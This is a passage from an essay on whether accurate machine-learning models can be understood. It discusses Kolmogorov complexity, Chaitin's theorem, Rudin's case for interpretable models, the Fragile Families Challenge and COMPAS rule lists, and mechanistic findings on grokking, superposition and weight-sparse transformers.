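max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − …

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. This network has 441 adjustable numbers, and a trained network might spread the same rule over many thousands. Rao's theorem is no obstacle to explaining either of them perfectly in one sentence.

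The theorem also concerns the model rather than the world. Suppose a network has learned the staircase lamp but gets 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations wrong, in no particular pattern. Listing those errors takes about 11,500 bits, so K(f) is far higher than the complexity of the staircase rule. The theorem correctly implies that the simple rule must disagree with the network somewhere. They disagree only on the 1,000 combinations the network gets wrong, so the rule describes the lamp better than the network does.

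Finally, the theorem implies only that a simpler explanation must disagree with the model in at least one case. In this example the rule matches the network in more than 99.9 percent of cases, which is close enough for nearly any purpose. Rao tries to show more, but some of the further results fail as stated. According to one lemma, any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero. A counterexample is a network that follows the staircase rule except when switches 1 and 2 are both on, where its outputs have no pattern. If nobody ever turns both on, the staircase rule has an average error of exactly zero, and it is much simpler than the network. Rao's proof does not account for how long a description of the network's behaviour in the unused cases might be.

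Another of Rao's theorems concerns random tables like the coin-toss lamp's. Rao claims that almost any such table is so irregular that every explanation even slightly shorter than the table errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because a program could store 60 percent of the table, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about 20 percent of the inputs. Rao's calculation holds only for programs of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, where n is the number of switches, or about 189,000 bits for the coin-toss lamp. The corrected result is still strong, because a program of that length is far too long for anyone to keep in mind and would still get at least a quarter of the cases wrong.

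Rao also argues that an explanation is simpler if it only has to match the model near one particular case. If a model's output can't change by more than L per unit of distance, a single number is accurate to within δ everywhere within a distance δ/L of that case. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses a program that returns the right number for each small region, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those numbers. The basic idea is still sound, because explaining one case, as with the burning car, doesn't require a rule for all of them.

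### Why nobody can prove that no short explanation exists

One short program that computes a function is enough to prove that the function's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Chaitin notes that if such a program exists, a systematic search will eventually find it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Proving that the complexity is high would require ruling out every short program, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

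Chaitin's theorem shows how serious this difficulty is. If a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check) never proves a false statement about complexity, then there is some number L such that the system can't prove K(s) > L for *any* particular string of bits s, even though K(s) is greater than L for all but finitely many strings.

The argument is a version of a paradox about "the least number that nobody can define in under a hundred words", a phrase that seems to define that number in far fewer. Consider a program that searches the system's proofs for one that some particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits, and then prints that string. Suppose the program is 100,000 bits long, including the axioms and the rules. If it ever printed a string, that string's complexity would be at most 100,000 bits, but the system would have proved that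 it was more than a million. Since the system proves no such falsehoods, the program must search forever, which means no such proof exists.

The table of the coin-toss lamp almost certainly has a complexity of more than a million bits, but the system can't prove this. As nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, points out, a system may even be able to prove that all but finitely many strings exceed the limit without being able to prove it of any particular string. Similar reasoning shows that no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string too complex for any program that short to print.

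Chaitin took the limit, L, as a measure of how much information a system's axioms contain. Raatikainen (1998) rejects this in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*. He accepts that every sound system has some limit, but shows that its value depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and that for any formal system some acceptable numbering makes the limit zero. L therefore doesn't measure how powerful a theory is.

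So the claim that a phenomenon has no short description may be impossible to prove even if it is true, although one short description would refute it. Still, Weinberger's side only needs to show that no model of a kind people can read does well, not that no possible program does. This can sometimes be shown by trying every model of that kind. For example, a computer can try all 81,920,000 five-line rule lists for 20 switches in which each of the first four lines checks one switch and the last gives a default. If none predicts well, that rules out lists of this kind, but the staircase lamp shows that it would be risky to conclude more.

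Optimists have a similar problem. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If people fail to understand some network for twenty years, a defender can always say that an explanation exists but has not been found, and Chaitin's theorem suggests that this reply will often be hard to refute.

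### Whether a short description is enough

Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of the mental effort it takes to understand a function. Chaitin goes further, saying that "comprehension is compression". If so, finding a short program for a phenomenon would be much the same as understanding it.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think understanding and compression are closely connected but not identical. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's two decades of astronomical records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring words, much as a program that makes .zip files does. Kepler's laws can be used to predict where Venus will be next month, while the stenographer's abbreviations reflect patterns in how Brahe wrote things down. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding consists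 in having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are connected. Such a model makes compression possible because people don't have to store what they can use it to predict.

They measure compression with a standard formula. A model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unpredicted, and L(D) is the length of the raw data. For the thirteen-switch lamp, the rule takes about 8,200 bits. With records of 5,000 cases, it would be cheaper just to write down the 5,000 outcomes. With 100,000 cases, the rule saves more than 90,000 bits. So a long, irregular rule is worth having only for someone with a great deal of data. This supports Weinberger's idea that learned models succeed because they can relate more data in finer detail than people can.

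But Queloz and Beckmann's account of opacity puts more weight on what people ask of a model. People need understanding that they can remember, use, demonstrate to others and teach. In effect, they look for a model that makes

L(D|M) + λL(M)

as small as possible, where λ expresses how much they care about simplicity. Developers who train a network for accuracy alone put little or no weight on simplicity in this sense, so they should expect what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to pass on.

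That is a plausible account of how opacity can arise from the way people build models, but it doesn't show that they can remove it without losing accuracy, because increasing λ leads to an accurate short model only if one exists. For the staircase lamp, a search that rewarded simplicity could replace a tangled network with one equally accurate sentence. For the thirteen-switch lamp, by the kind of counting Rao uses, any rule of 500 bits or fewer, about 60 typed characters, would almost certainly get at least a third of the cases wrong.

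A short description may also be complete and accurate yet unhelpful. Queloz and Beckmann's best example comes from logic, where a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that a single axiom written with this symbol is enough for all of basic logic. But "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and hardly anyone could reason that way. Queloz and Beckmann answer that such a system has a smaller vocabulary but needs longer statements, so it doesn't count as a good compression for everyday reasoning under their formula.

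This answer works less well for a network that has learned a board game by playing against itself. If the same program always produces the same starting weights and the same sequence of games, then the rules of the game and the training code fully describe the finished network. They might take up a few thousand lines, while the network has many millions of weights. This description leaves nothing unpredicted, so it is an excellent compression by the formula. But someone who read every line would still not know why the network made a particular move. As with rule 30, the difficulty is the enormous amount of computation between the description and the result.

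A long description does not always prevent understanding, either. A textbook of human physiology can run to a thousand pages, but students still learn from it because they can mostly understand how the kidney works without knowing about the inner ear. The table for the thirteen-switch lamp holds only about as much information as a thousand typed characters, but it is much harder to understand because knowing half of its entries does not help with the other half. For a phenomenon to resist explanation in the way Weinberger describes, its shortest accurate description would have to be long and also impossible to divide into parts that people can understand separately.

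## Whether accuracy and simplicity conflict when data are noisy

The best available model of a phenomenon may be simple even if the phenomenon itself has no short description, because a model can only use what was recorded. If a hospital's files leave out most of what makes patients ill, a few rules may predict illness as well as any model built from those files could.

Researchers often ask whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but they use the word "trade-off" for at least three claims:

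- No readable model is as accurate as the best opaque one.
- An equally accurate readable model exists, but nobody has a practical way to find it.
- People can find such a model, but only with more time, computing power or expertise than an opaque model takes.

Weinberger's argument from success is missing the premise that no simple model is as accurate as the complex one. It is not enough that such a model is hard to find with current methods or too expensive for the budget. These three claims are easy to confuse in practice, because if a developer tries one decision tree, finds it less accurate than a neural network and gives up, the result fits all of them.

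### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that Breiman urged statisticians to stop assuming simple formulas for how their data arose and to use whatever predicted best. He thought that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Breiman had helped create CART, a standard method for growing such trees, and later invented random forests, which predict better but combine too many trees for anyone to read.

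Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says that neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models on well-prepared tables of meaningful quantities.

In her later essay, Rudin argues that Breiman compared opaque models with readable ones that were too weak. A linear model has to make the risk of reoffending rise or fall steadily with age, whereas the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalized additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records, can fit that curve and still be readable. CART chooses one split at a time without checking whether another tree of the same size would be better overall, so when a CART tree predicts badly, a better tree may still exist. Breiman took a failure to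 find a good tree as evidence that there wasn't one, which was understandable given the computers of 1984. She says that programs can now find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, offered Breiman a counterexample at the time. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm. One company's data can't settle which of them is right, but Rudin also has a general argument for expecting such results when data are noisy.

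### From noise to simpler models

The argument starts from something Breiman himself pointed out. Many datasets have a large number of very different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class F that do nearly as well as the best one:

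Rashomon set = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f_best) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the share of training cases that f gets wrong, f_best is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ is a small margin, such as 0.01. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set. Rudin's idea is that if a great many different models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is probably readable.

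Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise could lead to this:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's errors more variable.
2. Because of this, training accuracy becomes a worse guide to accuracy on new cases.
3. Developers notice the difference on held-out data and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one, and some of these may be simpler still.

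Some invented numbers show how the first three steps work. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of cases wrong, and someone then flips 20 percent of the recorded outcomes at random. The model will now disagree with the records in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent of cases. The variance of an error that occurs with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that is truly close to the best satisfies

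L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) · log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n) · log(N/δ))

where L(f) is its error on new cases, n is the number of training cases, N is the number of models truly close to the best, and σ² is the largest variance among them. Take 1,000 training cases, a million such models and δ = 0.05. If 0.09 is the largest variance, a model's error on new cases could exceed its training error by up to 6.6 percentage points. With the flipped outcomes, the limit is 9.2 points. If the developer switches to a class with only 1,000 such models, it falls back to 6.8 points. So a simpler class can make up for the noise, provided it still contains an accurate model.

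The experiments fit this account. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, testing on held-out data led them to choose shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, a larger share of models was close to the best when the trees were shallower or the linear models used fewer inputs. When they kept the class of trees fixed and flipped up to 25 percent of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets still comes mostly from experiments like these, not from tight mathematical bounds.

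However, a large Rashomon set may not contain a readable model. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) consider the case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 percent of a class of 100,000 models were near-best, a sample of 526 would be enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99 percent probability. They call this example artificial, and readable models are not a random sample, since they all have a certain form. A more realistic condition is that for every complex model there is a simple one that behaves almost the same way.

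Noise favours simple models mainly when there are too few records to average it out, or when a simple model already comes close to the real pattern. Suppose that a fault makes the thirteen-switch lamp show the wrong state 20 percent of the time, at random. With 100,000 records, a program could take a majority vote for each relevant combination of switches and predict about 79 percent of new cases correctly, when the best possible is 80 percent. A rule of 500 bits or fewer would almost certainly get at most 60 percent right, so the accurate model is still a long, irregular table despite the noise. With only 5,000 records, the same program would get about 58 percent right, and a developer would lose much less accuracy by choosing a short rule.

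Rudin limits her argument to cases where the data are noisy enough and a simple class of models can represent the complex class well enough. She says the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise, as in image recognition, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She also accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language.

Nobody can check beforehand whether the truly near-best models include a simple one, because that depends on their errors on unseen cases. But Semenova and colleagues (2019) suggest that if several very different methods do about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a readable model is worth looking for.

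### A thousand causes and a table of 32 entries

Noise can come from unrecorded causes as well as from chance. To explain why data about people are noisy, Semenova and colleagues ask whether a released prisoner will find a job and how a patient's genes will interact with their diet. Weinberger would say that these outcomes have causes that the records usually leave out.

Suppose that 1,000 yes-or-no causes completely determine whether an applicant will default on a loan, by a rule as tangled as you like. The bank records only five of them. As far as the bank can tell, there are then only 2⁵ = 32 kinds of applicant. The best possible predictor is

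f*(x) = "default" if P(default | x) > ½, and "repay" otherwise

where x stands for the five recorded answers. This is a table with at most 32 entries, and it fits on one page. A neural network with a billion weights would have to give the same prediction for any two applicants with the same five answers, so it couldn't be more accurate than the table.

If 37 percent of the applicants with a certain set of answers default, the table predicts that they will all repay, and it is wrong about 37 percent of them. None of these defaults happened by chance, but the 995 unrecorded causes look like noise. Records on another million applicants would make the 37 percent figure more precise but wouldn't improve the predictions, although recording a sixth cause might.

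The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose that each cause is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others, and that applicants default if more than 500 of them are present. Even among applicants with all five recorded causes, only about 55 percent default. Overall, the best table is right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

So the best model can be simple even when the world is not. Rudin's 2018 argument is compatible with this, because it relies on data being finite and many models fitting them about equally well. She does not argue that nature has simple truths for machine learning to discover. Someone could therefore agree with Weinberger about the causes of loan defaults and with Rudin about the bank's model.

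In this example, complex causes make prediction worse without making the best model opaque. The world's complexity can explain why an accurate model is opaque only if the recorded data contain much of that complexity and there are enough data for a program to learn it.

### Thousands of variables and few people

The argument about the table no longer works when the data include thousands of variables about each person. Nearly every person is then unique, and the best possible predictor could be both enormous and very accurate.

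But a program still has to learn that predictor from the available people. Suppose researchers record 10,000 random, irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each of 100 people. By luck alone, the best of these facts will match the outcome (or its opposite) for about 70 of them. A program that can combine facts freely will find even closer matches, but they won't help it predict the outcome for anyone else. Simple models may therefore do best here too, but the reason is the shortage of data. With more people, an opaque model might gain an advantage, which it would never do with more applicants in the bank's table.

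The best-known test of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the design. A survey had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the data from birth to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, which they then checked against answers they had held back. The outcomes included the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The score was

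R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Someone who always guesses the average scores about 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, published the results in 2020. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables about each family, and many used complex machine-learning methods. The best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries only slightly outperformed the organisers' benchmark, an ordinary regression with four variables: three facts about the mother at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

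The scores for different outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes are much rarer than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 21 percent of the families in the training data had experienced a layoff and 23 percent had taken part in job training, but only 6 percent had been evicted. Predicting that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94 percent of the time without showing which families were at risk.

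This is better evidence than most comparisons of algorithms, because so many teams tried so many methods and nobody could tune a model to the hidden answers. It makes it unlikely that there was a strong pattern in these records that a more sophisticated method would have found. But the challenge alone can't show whether the predictions failed because the survey missed important causes or because 4,000 families were too few. A standard formula separates these two sources of error:

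E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f̂(X))²]

where m(X) is the average outcome among all people with the same recorded facts X. The first term on the right is the error that would remain even with a perfect model of those facts. The second is the error from failing to learn m, which better methods or more families could reduce.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) used a decomposition of this kind and long interviews with 40 families from the survey. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The first term could be large because, for example, a survey at age 9 can't record that a child's parents will divorce when she is 12. But 40 interviews are better for finding possible sources of error than for measuring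 how much each contributes.

A newer study, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), suggests that the six outcomes weren't unusual. Researchers tried to predict hundreds of life outcomes from many years of data about individuals. Accuracy was often low across many subjects, and machine learning did little better than a simple procedure. The researchers leave open how far this applies to other methods and data. The results fit Pardo-Guerra's doubts about social prediction and may also fit Weinberger's picture of human lives as full of accidents. But they don't support Weinberger's argument from success, because the models had so little success.

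### Manholes and a short list of rules

Much of the older evidence on Rudin's side comes from her own projects. From 2007 she worked with a team that tried to predict which manholes in New York City would catch fire or explode, using data that included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables from the late nineteenth century. Rudin says that when the team ran different algorithms on the same version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and rethink the problem. According to Rudin, this improved the predictions significantly, and the team's most accurate models were simple ones.

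If she is right, readability made the models more accurate. But this is her own account of a single project, and no second team worked with the same engineers to build an opaque model for comparison. Once people have corrected a dataset, they can also train an opaque model on it.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. A typical list predicts a new criminal charge within two years for:

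- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The rule list predicts no new charge for everyone else. The researchers divided the records into ten parts and tested rules learned from nine parts on the remaining one, repeating this for each part. The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Results varied between the ten parts by nearly two points, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

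This is good evidence that courts could replace COMPAS with a model they can read. It is weaker evidence about opaque models learned from data, because experts designed COMPAS. The study's comparison with eight other algorithms is more relevant to the dispute, because they included random forests and support vector machines, which are learned from data and hard to read. The study found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

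But all of these algorithms used only six facts about each person, coded as 13 yes-or-no features. Like the bank's 32 kinds of applicant, such data contain few patterns for an opaque model to find. The best reply is that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and was no more accurate on these records. Long questionnaires also create more chances for error. If staff enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

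The rule lists also show why people may fail to find a readable model that exists. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least one training case in 200. CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to choose from, which allow some 28 million lists with three rules and about 1.6 trillion with five. It uses mathematical results to discard most of these lists without testing them, and Rudin says it found the best list for these records in under a minute. A program that added one promising rule at a time might have missed that list.

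### Where recent comparisons find a gap

In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) still say that people often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and opaque ones. But their project uses sophisticated algorithms to look for readable replacements, which makes sense only if they think readable models with better performance exist.

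*XNNTab* (2025) gives some figures. It compares opaque methods, such as XGBoost, with logistic regression, decision trees and a new kind of neural network that its makers classify as fully interpretable. The new network, also called XNNTab, uses a technique for separating a network's internal values into features that people may be able to describe. The scores below are macro F1, which combines how many of the cases in a category a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and gives every category equal weight. A perfect score is 1. These are four of the seven datasets, with the study's abbreviations:

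| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On CR, logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost, as Rudin would expect. On CO and GE, the familiar readable models, logistic regression and decision trees, do much worse. But it would be risky to conclude that no readable model could do better, because XNNTab reduces the gap on GE from 0.19 to 0.004. On CO, XNNTab is still 0.064 behind. The comparison omits generalized additive models, one of the types of readable model that Rudin recommends.

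*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, and its results are a reason to try several types. When the task was to predict a quantity, a kind of generalized additive model and a method that searches for a short formula usually did best. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, no method was consistently better than the rest, and the researchers could not reliably tell from a dataset's characteristics which would do well. Methods that explicitly aim for small models took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". This supports the claim that readable models take more effort. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, so its results are not evidence about whether they are less accurate than opaque ones.

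The manhole project, the COMPAS comparison and Rudin's 2018 paper came before the newest opaque methods for tables. One of these, TabPFN, is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. A user gives it a table of past cases and a new case, and it makes a prediction without further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets with up to 10,000 cases. If that holds for noisy data too, it weakens Rudin's claim that methods perform about the same on such problems. But benchmarks mix noisy and less noisy tasks, so an average lead doesn't show whether TabPFN does better on the noisy ones.

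In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), researchers tried to make a similar model, TabICL, easier to inspect. Their version, KernelICL, predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

KernelICL gives more weight to past cases that are more similar to the new one. Across 55 datasets, its best version averaged 82.87 percent accuracy, compared with 83.33 percent for the best version of TabICL, or about one extra mistake in every 217 cases. The differences between KernelICL and the TabICL and TabPFN models tested were not statistically significant, although an average over many datasets can hide a larger loss on some of them.

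KernelICL is only partly readable, though. If a bank used it, a clerk could see which earlier applicants counted most towards a refusal. But a neural network computes which applicants are similar by turning each one into a list of 512 numbers with no obvious meaning. To understand why those earlier applicants counted, someone would still have to understand the network.

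## Whether networks for language and images can be made understandable

Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises chairs in photographs or continues a story. Rudin's argument from noise doesn't help much here, because a clear picture contains little noise. Networks in the standard image-recognition contest cut the error rate from 16 percent in 2012 to 2.3 percent in 2017 (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*).

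Anyone who wants to understand such a system therefore has to understand a network. This may be difficult because language and images contain too many entangled patterns for people to follow, or because of how networks store information or how training produces them. These causes are easier to tell apart in a network with a trivial subject.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 made 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to answer the others almost perfectly, but nothing in its more than 200,000 weights looked like addition.

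The researchers worked out its method. For a number a, the network calculates cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number. It combines the positions of the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

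The sum runs over a few values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the researchers' main network. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37, which makes a + b − c equal to 113 and every cosine equal to 1. If all five values of k count equally, 37 scores 5 and the next number, 38, scores about −2. With k = 1 alone, 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could put 38 ahead.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing the parts of the calculation that the account relied on, and the network failed. When they removed the other parts, the network did about as well or better. A child can learn to add on a clock, so the difficulty of the subject didn't make this network opaque.

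Earlier in its training, the same network had memorised the 3,800 or so sums it was shown and got most others wrong. It switched to the trigonometric method much later, a kind of delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A single training run, with one design and one set of data, therefore produced first a long table of memorised answers and then a compact method. Both versions answered every training sum correctly.

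Similar networks can also learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks take the midpoint between the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint's direction still identifies the sum, but its distance from the centre is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Networks that use this method therefore give less confident answers for those sums. Some networks used several methods at once.

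Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either of these methods, so knowing how a network adds reveals little about addition. This is another reason to be careful about inferring the world's structure from a network's. It also means that people who understand one network may have to start again with the next. Still, both methods are short, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find readable algorithms inside larger networks. That hope needs some caution, because Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what the correct answers were and could look for mathematics that produced them, while nobody has a comparable definition of a good summary of a novel.

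### More features than neurons

Researchers have found parts they can understand in large networks too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes a 2014 study of an image network whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. But many neurons respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than it has neurons.

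*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, includes a small example in which two neurons keep track of five features. The network gives each feature an arrow in a plane, with 72 degrees between one arrow and the next. If feature A is present, the two neurons take the coordinates of A's arrow as their values. To read a feature back, suppose a later layer measures how far these values point along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero. This is what it gets:

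| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right in the first two rows, but in the last row, A and C together look like a weak B. Such mistakes matter little if the features are rare. If each is present in one case in 100, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in about one case in 1,000. But anyone who looks at the neurons one at a time will be confused, because the first responds to all five features.

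The features in this example don't interact at all, so their entanglement comes entirely from the shortage of neurons. With five neurons, each feature could have its own. The world also plays a part, because packing features together works only if most of them are absent most of the time. That is probably true of language, since any particular topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, chess or kidney stones, is absent from most sentences.

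Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a sum of a few items from a long list. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on networks with billions of weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that one such item corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But they also cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different lists, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests. They have a reason to stress these problems, because they work for Guide Labs, which is developing an alternative. Still, if the list depends on chance, it's hard to be sure that its items are the ones the original network uses.

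Barez and colleagues conclude that methods for understanding networks have lagged behind what networks can do, and warn that this gap could widen as models grow. So some researchers have stopped trying to interpret networks after training and instead train them in ways meant to make them easier to understand.

### Training networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code so that nearly all the weights were zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections has little chance to mix many features.

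The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it has to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could reach a loss of 0.15 while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent in a typical case.

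The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuits made the models much worse at the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between places in the text, then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the quoted text. Knowing this lets people predict what the model would have done with a different opening mark.

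Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close very long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary, dense models of similar ability, so the finding from the sparse model carried over to them.

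The bracket example also shows that a network can be more complicated than what it models. The correct rule is to add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket. The network instead learned a rough substitute that usually works, and explaining its mistakes would require describing that substitute.

But when the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a larger network improved both the circuits and the predictions. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce readable versions of the most capable models.

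Researchers have proposed a method for existing models that takes less computation. They train a sparse network alongside a dense one and add components that translate between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, which became much more likely to choose the other type. This suggests that a readable network could help people understand an unreadable one, at least for simple behaviour.

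These results support the modest version of the trade-off, in which people can have a readable model if they spend more resources on it. They don't establish that an equally good readable version of a large language model exists. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took roughly a day. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

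In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights people could describe without first choosing a task. Their program set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short descriptions of those places, such as "passages with verbs like 'called' or 'shouted'". If a description was right, restoring the weight only in the places it described should undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo at most 25 percent.

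In OpenAI's sparse model, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights passed the strictest version of this test, which used ten further samples of text. In another sparse model 9.6 percent passed, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training therefore helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

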